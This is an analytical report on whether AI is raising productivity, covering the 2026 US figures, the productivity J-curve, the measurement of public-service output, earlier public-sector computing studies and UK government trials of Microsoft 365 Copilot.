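A benefits agency faces little competitive pressure, because its claimants can't take their claims to a better-run rival and it doesn't close if it is slow. Ministers can cut its budget and auditors can criticise it, but neither automatically moves work from the worst office to the best. Computers took roughly two decades to show up in the private sector's productivity figures. The wait could be longer for government, and the history gives less reason to assume that the gains will arrive at all.

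### AI in the 2026 figures

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, and seems high mainly because growth in the previous period was so weak.

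Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI had become visible in the productivity data. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He pointed to a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because output had kept growing at a healthy pace, he reasoned, each worker must have been producing more. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) had described how measured productivity dips while firms invest and rises afterwards. Brynjolfsson believed that firms were now moving from investing in AI to this later stage, which he called the "harvest".

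Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. Fortune reported that he adapted Solow's remark to AI and saw no sign of the technology in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of most large companies outside the technology giants. Brynjolfsson himself advised caution because productivity figures are volatile, according to Slashdot. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the third-quarter figure at 3.6% and raised it by 1.3 points about a month later, a revision larger than the gap between growth since 2019 and growth in the previous cycle.

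Timing is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's case. Carollo and colleagues concluded that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity was still small. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. According to another Yicai article, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thought that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He put productivity growth over that period at 2.1% a year, or about 14% in total, so AI would account for less than 4% of the increase. In July, before the strong third quarter, the economist Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that growth in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026.

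Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). But 高 described a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which more than 80% said that AI had made no measurable difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but the executives spent an average of only an hour and a half a week on it.

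Brynjolfsson has a long-standing bet with Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts that he will win if the productivity gains from AI have begun to arrive. Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so he would lose only if it fell below about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. A win would not prove him right about AI, because the bet doesn't cover the cause of the growth. It also would not show whether public agencies had become more productive, because the nonfarm business figures exclude government.

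## Why can measured productivity fall before it rises, and can government figures show it?

Brynjolfsson's argument that American firms have begun to "harvest" their AI investments comes from a model of how new technology distorts productivity statistics. He, Daniel Rock and Syverson observed that the national accounts record the labour used in complementary investment but mostly miss the intangible capital it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are building this capital, and too high once it starts to raise output. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve because the error, plotted over time, dips and then climbs like a letter J.

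### Ten staff repair the data

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 staff who close 100 cases a day. Ten of them spend two years merging duplicate records and correcting errors, while the other 90 close 90 cases a day. When the records are clean, the ten return to casework, and all 100 staff together close 120 cases a day.

| Invented figures | Before | During the repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed per day | 100 | 90 | 120 |
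| Cases closed per member of staff | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Cases closed plus repair work, per member of staff | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The usual measure, in the second row, falls by 10% and then rises by a third. Productivity never falls in the last row, which counts each day of repair work as one case because each of the ten people doing it would otherwise have closed one case that day.

At 250 working days a year, the agency closes 5,000 fewer cases during the repair and 5,000 more the year after, so it makes up the loss by the end of the third year. If the repair doesn't help, staff go back to closing 100 cases a day and the agency never makes up the 5,000. The figures for the first two years are the same either way, so a fall in productivity is no evidence that a rise will follow.

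Even when a repair succeeds, the gain may disappear from the figures. If 100 new claims arrive each day, the agency clears its backlog in the third year and then has enough work for only about 84 of its staff. Unless the other 16 leave or move to other work, closures per member of staff drop back to 1.0. Records also go out of date, and if five people have to keep them clean, the remaining 95 can close 114 claims a day rather than the 120 that all 100 could close.

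### The growth-accounting equation

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson extend ordinary growth accounting by adding hidden investment to the output and hidden capital to the inputs:

*Y* + *φI* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *U*, *L*)

*Y* is the output that statisticians count, *I* is the quantity of hidden investment and *φ* is its price. On the other side, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is labour and *U* is the hidden capital that past investment has built up. *F* describes how much these inputs can produce together, and *A* is true TFP. Statisticians see only *Y*, *K* and *L*, so their figure for TFP growth differs from the true one by

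error = −*h* × *G* + (1 − *h*) × *H* + *C*

where

- *h* is hidden investment as a share of all output, counted and uncounted;
- *G* is the growth that ordinary capital and labour contribute, which is the growth rate of each multiplied by its share of counted output;
- *H* is the growth that hidden capital contributes, worked out in the same way;
- *C* is the growth rate of the counted share of output, 1 − *h*.

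The −*h* × *G* part is there because some of the extra labour and capital goes into assets that nobody counts as output. The (1 − *h*) × *H* part has the opposite effect, because hidden capital raises counted output and statisticians, who do not list it as an input, count its contribution as productivity. *C* is negative while firms are shifting effort towards hidden investment and positive when they shift it back.

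At the benefits agency the number of staff never changes, so *G* is zero. When the repair starts, *h* rises from zero to 10%, which makes *C* −10% and accounts for the whole fall in measured productivity. When the repair ends, the counted share recovers from 90% to 100%, a rise of 11%, and the clean records add another 20%. Together these raise measured productivity by a third (1.11 × 1.2 ≈ 1.33).

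The model treats clean records as an input, like a new machine. If the records account for all of the extra 20 cases, the agency's true TFP has not changed, because the agency has better equipment rather than better methods. A minister would still regard 20% more cases from the same staff as a gain.

Hidden investment produces a J-curve only when its pace changes. American firms have spent heavily on research and development (R&D) for decades, with plenty of hidden investment alongside it, but the spending has been steady enough that the two errors nearly cancel out. Likewise, an agency that had always kept a few people on data upkeep would show neither a dip nor a jump in measured productivity.

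### How large is the hidden output?

Nobody observes *h* or *U* directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson assumed that hidden capital grows as fast as ordinary capital. They also allowed for the way statisticians usually work out capital's share of income, as whatever remains after wages. The equation then becomes

true TFP growth = (1 − *h*) × measured TFP growth + *h* × (growth in hidden investment − growth in ordinary capital)

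If hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by 10% a year, while ordinary capital grows by 3% and measured TFP by 1%, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (10% − 3%) = 1.3%.

They inferred the amount of hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its processes and skills. Across listed American firms between 1962 and 2017, each dollar of assets on the balance sheet was associated with about $1 of market value. Each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with about $2.70 in the simplest comparison and about $1.75 after adjusting for sales and administrative spending.

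They had no comparable company data on computers and software, so they assumed that each dollar of either went with $10 of market value, a little below the earlier estimate of about $12. This assumption implies $9 of unrecorded investment for every dollar a firm spent on software.

Under that assumption, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in the 2021 published version of their paper that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap and hardware for about three percentage points. The adjustment does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Hidden investment was also large before then, so counting it increases the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points a year.

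The 15.9% figure depends on the earlier estimate of $10, which has a margin of error from roughly $4 to $20. If the true figure were $2, each dollar of software would come with $1 of hidden investment instead of $9. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson ran their calculations with several lower values and found smaller gaps, though the gaps for software were still noticeable.

Share prices are also a doubtful guide to hidden capital. The model assumes perfect competition, and the method assumes that investors price firms correctly. If a software company is valuable because it has no serious rivals, or because investors are overexcited, the method counts the excess value as processes and skills. The estimated value of a dollar of R&D varied a lot from year to year, which is odd if it reflects assets that firms build up slowly. The method also misses hidden investment that does not accompany recorded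 investment, so it could miss the work of a firm that spent a year cleaning its customer records without buying anything.

The strong American figures of 2025 and 2026 may mean that firms have moved from investing in unmeasured capital to earning returns on it. If so, the model implies that official statistics now overstate TFP growth, because they attribute the output of that capital to productivity.

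### Firms that adopted AI

In the model, the dip in productivity is an error in the statistics, but McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found a fall that was at least partly real. They combined Census Bureau surveys and accounts for about 28,500 American factories in 2021, and for about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. The surveys came before generative AI, so the AI they covered was mostly machine vision, forecasting and maintenance software.

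Factories that used more AI were less productive than otherwise similar ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity in 2021. When McElheran and colleagues compared firms with their own earlier performance, the loss was about 2%.

Another method gave an estimated productivity loss of 44%. It used whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, and assumed that this affects productivity only through a plant's use of AI. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on expertise, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised, and the researchers suggest that they had less or worse data to train their systems. This explanation fits the claim that AI needs good data, but the researchers proposed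 it after seeing the results, and the study did not measure data quality.

Other changes point to real disruption inside the factories. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. Those plants abandoned established routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, and McElheran and colleagues estimate that this could explain about half of their loss. A benefits agency runs a similar risk if some of its working rules exist only in its caseworkers' habits.

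The evidence for a later rise is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, with labour productivity rising by an extra 0.3% for each standard deviation of AI use. That gain would offset less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The comparison covers only firms that survived until 2021, which probably overstates AI's benefit. Failing agencies usually stay open, so an average across public bodies would include them.

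McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that AI use in plants was associated with newer technology, such as cloud computing and predictive analytics, rather than with older on-premises computers. This helps predict which plants adopt AI, but not how much they gain from it.

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, tested for complementarity directly, using data on more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. They scored each technical field by how often its patents also involved AI, and gave each firm the average score of the fields where it held patents. They measured each firm's own AI capability by its job advertisements, its AI assets and how often its annual reports mentioned AI.

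AI capability was associated with higher productivity in fields with high scores and lower productivity in fields with scores near zero. The differences were small. Among firms with equal AI capability, moving from the lowest possible score to the highest raised labour productivity by 3% of a standard deviation and total factor productivity by 2%. A second method, which used variation in local government policies promoting AI, gave effects 10 to 20 times larger, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

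Changes in the technical field mattered, while a firm's own shifts between fields made no detectable difference. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise firms in unready fields to wait. These results only weakly support repairing government data first, because a patent score is a poor measure of whether a firm's customer records are accurate. The advice also suits government agencies less well, because waiting will not correct their records, whereas a manufacturer can wait for universities and suppliers to develop better tools for its industry.

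### What is a public service worth?

Public agencies have no share price, so nobody can infer their hidden capital from market values. Most of what they produce has no price either. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), public services make up around 20% of British output, and statisticians value them either by assuming that a service is worth what it costs or by counting what it delivers and adjusting for quality.

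The cost method values output at the cost of producing it, so measured productivity, which is output divided by input, is always one. An agency that repaired its data would score 1.0 before, during and after the project. If AI later let it handle the same cases with 80 staff instead of 100, its recorded output would fall by 20%, in line with its costs.

British statisticians began to count government output directly in the late 1990s, instead of setting it equal to inputs, according to ab Iorwerth's *How to Measure Government Productivity*. The economist Tony Atkinson set out principles for the new approach in a 2005 review, and Britain now adjusts for quality in 55% of its public services by volume. But The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity* reported that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) still sets output equal to inputs for a third of services, including defence,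 because nobody has a good way to count what defence produces.

To measure output directly, statisticians count each type of activity, weight it by what it costs to deliver, and adjust the total for quality where they can. An extra hip replacement adds more to a hospital's measured output than an extra physiotherapy session because it costs more to deliver.

Better quality could be a large part of the benefit of data repair. Suppose clean records raise the share of cases an agency decides correctly from 80% to 96%, while it still closes 100 cases a day. The agency now makes 20% more correct decisions, but its count of closed cases does not change.

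Cost weights can also make an improvement look like a decline. If statisticians treat a £60 caseworker decision and a £10 automated decision as separate products, automating half of 100 claims cuts measured output from £6,000 to £3,500, even though the agency still decides 100 claims. The UK Statistics Authority recommended that the ONS consider equal weights for services that are worth the same but cost different amounts. The health figures already use equal weights for an operation that patients can have with or without an overnight stay.

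### The missing figures for benefits

A similar problem arose in benefits administration when Universal Credit replaced six older benefits with one. A household that once had three separate claims might now have a single one. Because the ONS measured output by counting case files, the reform could have appeared to cut productivity by up to 86%, even though its purpose was to remove duplicated work. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the ONS stopped using the measure in 2018 and went back to setting output equal to inputs.

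While that treatment applies, the official figures cannot show whether AI has made DWP more or less productive, or whether a data repair project has been worthwhile. The Authority recommended weighting Universal Credit claims by the value of the benefits they deliver. One claim that replaced three would then count for as much as the three combined. This would remove the false fall in productivity, but staff who spent two years repairing records would still appear as a cost with no output.

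The Authority also recommended valuing some preventive services at the cost they avoid, multiplied by the probability of avoiding it. Statisticians might count the repair of records in the same way. If correcting a record removed a 10% chance of a later investigation costing £300, the correction would count as £30 of output. The Authority had services such as diabetes programmes and family support in mind, and it wanted good evidence on the probabilities before using the method. Few agencies could supply that evidence for their records.

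Even with better measures, AI's effect would be hard to see in the national total. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, reports that British public service productivity fell by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2009 and rose by 0.7% a year over the next decade. It then fell by 14% in 2020 and had not recovered by 2024. Central administration accounted for about 2% of departmental spending in 2024–25. If AI raised productivity in all central administration by 20%, and the Office for National Statistics captured the whole gain, the total would rise by roughly 0.4%, which is less than an average year's growth in the 2010s.

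The official measure of productivity can rise without the government saving money. The ONS compares output with the quantity of staff, goods and equipment, and ignores changes in what they cost. The IFS estimates that this measure rose by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, while the output that each pound of funding bought fell by 0.3% a year, because pay and other prices rose faster than productivity. An AI tool could likewise save staff hours without shrinking a department's budget, if the supplier raised its charges.

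The United States has less data on government productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to compare federal agencies' output with their staff time, but it ended the programme in the 1990s. So no official series for federal agencies as a group covers the years when they moved services online or the years since they began to use AI.

### Counting public intangible capital

SPINTAN, an EU-funded research project in the 2010s, tried to measure the hidden capital of public bodies. The economists Carol Corrado, Jonathan Haskel and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio extended their method for firms, which treats spending on software, databases, training and better organisation as investment instead of a running cost. Economists could use such estimates to add the repair work to an agency's output and the clean records to its inputs, as the J-curve model requires.

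The method values an asset by what it cost. If each of the ten staff who repaired the data cost £40,000 a year, the clean records would enter the accounts at £800,000. But closing 120 cases a day at the old rate would take 20 more staff, so the records are worth £800,000 every year they last, provided there are enough cases to close. If the repair had failed, the records would be worth nothing but would still enter the accounts at £800,000. Estimates like these can show how much governments invest in data, but not whether a dip in productivity leads to a gain.

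An agency whose output falls after it adopts AI could find out whether the missing hours went into better records or were lost. It would need to log the hours staff spend repairing data, and check a sample of decisions for accuracy before, during and after the repairs. Asking staff how much time an AI tool saves them would not be enough, because their answers leave out the hours colleagues spent preparing the data.

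## Did earlier waves of computing raise productivity in public bodies?

Few agencies log how staff spend their time or check samples of past decisions, so researchers who studied earlier waves of computing relied on output that was already counted. Police departments count arrests, hospitals count admissions, and American states record how quickly they pay unemployment benefits. These cases are useful for comparison because some of the bodies changed their management or had skilled technicians nearby when they computerised, while others only bought the machines.

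### Agencies that bought more computers

Between 1987 and 1992, American federal agencies that expanded their computing faster also raised output per employee faster. *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in US Federal Government Agencies, 1987–92* (Lehr and Lichtenberg, 1998) found that, across 44 agencies, a 10% rise in computer assets per employee was associated with a rise of about 0.6% in output per employee, after controlling for changes in pay, other spending and staff numbers. The output data came from a Bureau of Labor Statistics programme that has since ended, and the value of each agency's computers came from a market research firm.

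With so few agencies, the estimate is imprecise, and the gain could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%. That makes it hard to say whether computers were an unusually good investment. If they earned only a normal return, a 10% increase in computers would raise output by a tenth of their share of costs. A gain of 0.6% would be normal if computers made up 6% of costs, but well above normal if they made up 2%. In the 1996 version of their paper, Lehr and Lichtenberg thought the return was higher than on other equipment but called the evidence inconclusive. The result also depends on how they measured computing. When they counted personal computers, terminals or systems per employee instead of using their value, they found no clear link with productivity.

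State governments show a similar pattern. *Information Technology and Administrative Efficiency in U.S. State Governments* (Pang, Tafti and Krishnan, 2014) estimated the least that each state could have spent on the services it provided, and treated any spending above that as inefficiency. An extra dollar of IT budget per resident was associated with $1.13 in efficiency gains. If that figure does not already subtract the extra dollar, the net gain is 13 cents.

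A follow-up by the same researchers, covering all 50 states from 2001 to 2005, found a much larger figure. Each extra dollar of IT spending was associated with a $3.49 fall in total state spending, according to Kern (2015), in *Study Shows Government IT Investments Produce Returns*. However, lower spending is a poor measure of productivity because a state can also spend less by doing less.

As with private firms, good management could explain all three results. A governor intent on efficiency, for example, may fund IT while cutting other spending. Total IT budgets also cover both replacing old systems and buying new tools, so these studies cannot show which of the two helped.

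### Police management and hospital skills

More is known about police departments, because a national survey asked them what they used computers for. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2007) matched the survey with FBI crime figures for 1987 to 2003. The data cover about 8,600 American police agencies, more than 1,800 of them in at least four survey years. Agencies used computers for an average of 11% of nine possible functions, such as dispatching officers or storing criminal histories, in 1987 and 64% in 2003.

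Police departments with more computers had higher clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that lead to an arrest). But the link disappeared when Garicano and Heaton compared each department with its own past. Computers did not reduce staffing either. A department that went from computerizing none of the nine functions to all of them employed roughly 6% to 9% more people than others with a similar workload. The share of its staff in technical support rose by four to seven percentage points, and its recruits spent at least 100 more hours in training.

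A J-curve would predict gains after a few years, once departments had learned to use the machines. Garicano and Heaton tested for this by adding computer use from the previous survey, usually three years earlier, and found almost no effect on crime or clearance rates. A longer delay gave similar results.

Computers also distorted the crime figures. Departments recorded about 10% more offences once they kept their records on computers. The increase came from crimes that often go unreported, such as theft, while recorded homicides and car thefts did not clearly change. If police make arrests for 22 of 100 recorded crimes, and then record 110 crimes with the same number of arrests, the clearance rate drops from 22% to 20% even though they are solving as many crimes as before. Adjusting for the extra records removed the apparent rise in crime but did not reveal a benefit from computers.

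One group of departments did better. In 1994 the New York police introduced Compstat, in which commanders attend regular meetings to explain the crime patterns in their areas and what they are doing about them. Garicano and Heaton looked for departments that combined five practices associated with it:

- computer analysis of crime data;
- a set method for solving recurring problems;
- the use of results to set priorities and evaluate officers;
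- officers assigned to particular areas;
- better-educated officers.

Departments with all five practices had a clearance rate 2.2 percentage points higher, about a tenth above the average. None of the practices made a clear difference alone.

This fits the idea that computers and management are complements, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that computers alone did little. The survey asked about most of these practices only from 1997, by which time many large departments had already adopted them. Garicano and Heaton therefore had to compare departments with each other instead of following each one through the change. A department with all five practices probably had capable leaders and might have solved more crimes anyway. The answers were also erratic. Police in Little Rock, Arkansas, reported using one problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003, but not in 2000. Garicano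 and Heaton call this part of their work "only suggestive". RAND, a research institute, later advised researchers to collect data on how police use their systems as well as which systems they buy.

Electronic hospital records are a closer match for the data repair that AI is supposed to need, because they bring together test results, prescriptions and other details that hospitals used to keep in separate places. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) tracked costs per admission at 4,231 American hospitals from 1996 to 2009. On average, costs did not fall after a hospital adopted electronic records, and in many of the comparisons they rose by 1% or 2%.

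The average combines different results from different places. Dranove and colleagues identified the quarter of counties where the largest share of firms made IT or used it heavily. They reasoned that a hospital there could more easily hire people who knew how to fit new software to an organisation. In the table, basic systems combine and store records, support diagnosis and replace paper order forms, while in advanced ones doctors enter their own orders and notes.

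| Change in cost per admission, from three years after adoption | Basic records | Advanced records |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with the most IT-intensive industry | −3.4% | −2.2% |
| Other counties | +1.3% | +3.8% |

The 1.3% rise is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 2.2% fall only just passes a loose statistical test. For the average hospital, with annual costs of $61 million, the advanced system would save about $1.3 million a year in the first group and add about $2.3 million in the second. In the published version, Dranove and colleagues report that costs in the less favourable places were still higher after six years, which could be a long delay or a permanent loss.

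A hospital's own experience with software mattered for a shorter time. Hospitals that already employed more programmers, or used more clinical and business software, avoided much of the initial rise in costs from advanced electronic records. The others caught up within about three years, perhaps because they hired the expertise they lacked.

Costs moved similarly in the two groups of counties before adoption, so an existing trend probably does not explain the gap. Dranove and colleagues also tried to isolate the records' effect using factors that made adoption more likely, such as being close to a supplier, but those estimates were weak. The study left out federal hospitals, and many of the rest were private, so it is indirect evidence about public bodies. It also measured costs but not patients' health, and hospitals that spent more may have given better care.

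### Pandemic benefits on COBOL systems

The police and hospital studies did not measure how old the underlying systems were, but the pandemic made it possible to compare old systems with newer ones. Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, and in March 2020 claims rose far above any level recorded since 1967. At the time, 28 states still processed benefits with software written in COBOL, and 22 had moved to newer systems.

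*COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compared the two groups of states before and after the national emergency declaration of 13 March. Between then and the end of the year, credit and debit card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 points more there, or about four points more after adjusting for further differences between states.

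To convert the lost spending into dollars, Navarrete counted only the four months when the federal government was adding $600 a week to benefits, and only the types of spending that people usually put on cards. In the 28 states these came to roughly $4.3 trillion a year, so the loss was

0.028 × (121 ÷ 365) × $4.3 trillion ≈ $40 billion

Modernising the systems would have cost far less than the estimated loss. Wisconsin signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million to replace its old systems, and 28 such contracts would come to about $460 million, assuming Wisconsin's project is typical and keeps to its budget. Even ten times that amount would be less than an eighth of the estimated loss. However, the loss fell on households and shops, so a state treasury that paid for a new system would not have recovered most of the money.

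Wisconsin also shows how the old systems took up staff time. Its system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. When the system rejected a claim, a person had to deal with it. Rejections rose from between 50,000 and 100,000 a year to more than 250,000 in 2020, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. The number of staff rose almost ninefold, while rejections rose about fivefold at most. Some of the extra work came from new federal programmes that made each claim harder to settle.

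Old systems also influenced the law. Many policymakers in Washington would have preferred to raise benefits as a share of each person's former wage, but knew that some states would take months to reprogram their systems. Congress instead added $600 a week to every claimant's benefits, and the median claimant received more than they had earned in their old job. A comparison between states does not show this drawback, because it affected all of them.

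Political differences between states are the main threat to Navarrete's estimate. COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more, so they would have spent less even with perfect benefit systems. Allowing for each state's Republican vote in 2016 cut the spending gap from 4.1 points to 2.8. If voting only partly captures caution, caution probably explains some of the remaining gap too. Allowing for the governor's party as well lowered the estimate to between 2.1 and 2.6 points, while matching each COBOL state with similar states gave 3.7 to 4.8.

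The estimate also looks large compared with the measured delays. Navarrete cites other economists who found that the whole $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Cards account for about half of consumer spending, so the COBOL gap would equal about 1.4% of total spending even if only card spending fell. That is half the effect of the entire supplement, yet the recorded difference was only two to four extra late payments per hundred.

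Part of the answer may be that the payment records start only when a claimant manages to file, so they leave out the days people spent on crashed websites and jammed phone lines, and the people who gave up. In April 2020, the number of people receiving a first payment was about 32 times the normal monthly level in COBOL states and 36 times in other states, which could mean that more people gave up where systems were old. When claimants spend less, local businesses also earn less. Still, the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Navarrete found no clear effect among the poorest quarter of consumers, which is odd if missing benefits were the cause, although that estimate is imprecise.

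### COBOL or under-investment?

COBOL can do anything that a newer language can. According to Ad Hoc's blog post *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), New Jersey never hired any COBOL programmers, despite a widely reported search for them. The fault was in the part of the system that handled online forms, which could not cope with the number of users. Ad Hoc is paid to build government software, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but Navarrete does not blame the language alone either. He uses COBOL as a marker for systems that states had not modernised, and accepts that these systems may have been out of date in other ways, such as having no mobile website.

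Before the pandemic, the states that used COBOL had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, so they were not simply worse at running benefits. California and New Jersey, which had relatively generous safety nets, kept their old systems, while Florida and North Carolina, which had less generous benefits, replaced theirs. The old systems became a handicap when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time. Adding AI to a benefits system also means changing it, so a department whose old software has been adequate for years could discover the problem only when it tries to connect a new tool.

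The newer systems did not perform well in absolute terms. In every month from July to December 2020, more than 15% of first payments took over 70 days in both groups of states, compared with less than 2.5% before the pandemic. Something the two groups shared must account for most of the delay, and the size of the surge is an obvious candidate.

Funding is another obstacle to higher productivity. In *Poor Performance as a Predictable Outcome*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2022) blame states' poor administration of unemployment insurance on the way the federal government funds it. The funding depends on workload, takes no account of performance, and does not let states keep what they save. A state that invests in a faster service therefore gets no reward, and may have to pay out more in benefits because claiming is easier.

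Service was already getting worse before the pandemic. Under the federal standard, a state should make at least 87% of first payments within about three weeks. The national figure was 88.9% in 1997–2004, 84.2% in 2005–2012 and 74.2% in 2013–2021. The last period includes the pandemic, but Lachowska and colleagues also found that the system had become more sensitive to increases in claims. Their estimates imply that doubling claims lowered the on-time share by about three percentage points before 2013 and about seven afterwards.

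Abt Global's *UI Administrative Costs Study* (2026), written for the US Department of Labor, found that states were short of money to administer unemployment insurance before the recessions of 2008 and 2020 and had surpluses afterwards. The money came too late to pay for preparation. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that favours reforming the funding, compares this in *Getting the job done on unemployment insurance* to a leaking roof that nobody repairs until a storm.

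Under-investment explains why the whole system was fragile, but it doesn't explain as well why COBOL states did worse, since all states worked under the same federal funding formula. States could add their own money, but this covered only 8% of administrative costs over 22 years. Poor funding plausibly left many states with systems that were hard to change and therefore did worse in a crisis. The evidence does not show that translating the code into a newer language would have prevented the delays. A state that only translated its code would still have had the same web forms, manual checks and staff shortage.

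### Management, skills and data

Management and skills are the complements to computing with the most evidence behind them. Computers were associated with better policing where commanders had to act on the data, and with cheaper hospital care where technical skills were easy to find. Lachowska and colleagues argue that even the best technology cannot guarantee good service while funding does not depend on performance. The studies of private firms reached similar conclusions about management and skills.

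Hospitals that installed the most advanced kind of electronic records where skills were scarce ended up with higher costs. Because electronic records are data infrastructure, this result casts doubt on the expectation that data repair will pay for itself. The British departments that most need better records may also be short of the people who could make those records useful.

But none of these researchers measured how accurate an agency's records were, or whether one system could read another's records. Management and skills may stand out partly because the surveys asked about them. Compstat depends on current, reliable crime data, and Garicano and Heaton could not separate the value of the data from the value of the meetings.

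## What have trials of AI in government measured?

The best-known trials of AI in British government relied on staff's own estimates of how they spent their time, unlike the studies of police and hospital computing. Three of these trials covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails, summarises documents and meetings, and searches the files its user has permission to open. Copilot is a stand-alone assistant because it works inside office programs such as Word and Outlook, not in the systems that hold case records.

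### Three trials of Copilot

The most quoted figure, 26 minutes saved per person per day, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). In the last three months of 2024, 12 public bodies gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff. Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

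Only 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had not used Copilot, whereas, judging by usage records, about a fifth of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If everyone who did not answer saved no time, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about nine (0.36 × 26). Respondents also guessed how much time they saved, and there was no comparison group to check their guesses against.

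One of the 12 bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 700 of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff it chose at random. For a week in November, it asked them to keep a diary of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, and volunteers were about twice as likely to send one as randomly chosen staff. The random selection could have supported a fair test only if the department had also collected diaries from staff without licences.

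The department then watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Set task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
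| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average covers only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of the gaps. The tests also date from early 2025, so the slide and spreadsheet scores are a poor guide to current tools. But the email result casts doubt on the diaries. Staff reported in their diaries that they saved about 12 minutes per email, while the test email took less than eight minutes in total without Copilot. Real emails may take longer, but the department's view that bias had little effect on the diaries seems too optimistic.

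Usage records raise the same doubt about the 26-minute saving. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes.

DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 staff without licences in similar grades and business areas. Its headline estimate was that users spent 19 fewer minutes a day on eight routine tasks. DWP did not assign licences at random or survey anyone before the trial, so it could not tell whether the two groups had already worked differently.

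The estimate depends heavily on DWP's adjustment for interest in AI. Users spent 10 minutes less than non-users before any adjustment, and 11 minutes less once DWP allowed for grade, age, type of job and health. Also allowing for interest in AI increased the gap to 19 minutes. DWP reasoned that keen staff tend to spend longer on such tasks, which would hide part of the saving. But users had already spent months with Copilot when DWP asked how interested they had been, and a good experience may have changed their answers.

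The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. It appears to be the saving on a typical task, not on a whole day, because DWP's estimates for the eight tasks average 19 minutes, ranging from nine for meeting notes to 26 for searching. By these estimates, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour.

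The trials' results also differ for individual tasks. For scheduling meetings, the Government Digital Service reported a saving of nine minutes and DWP a saving of 19. The Department for Business and Trade reported a loss of about 36 minutes per task, though from only 14 diary entries.

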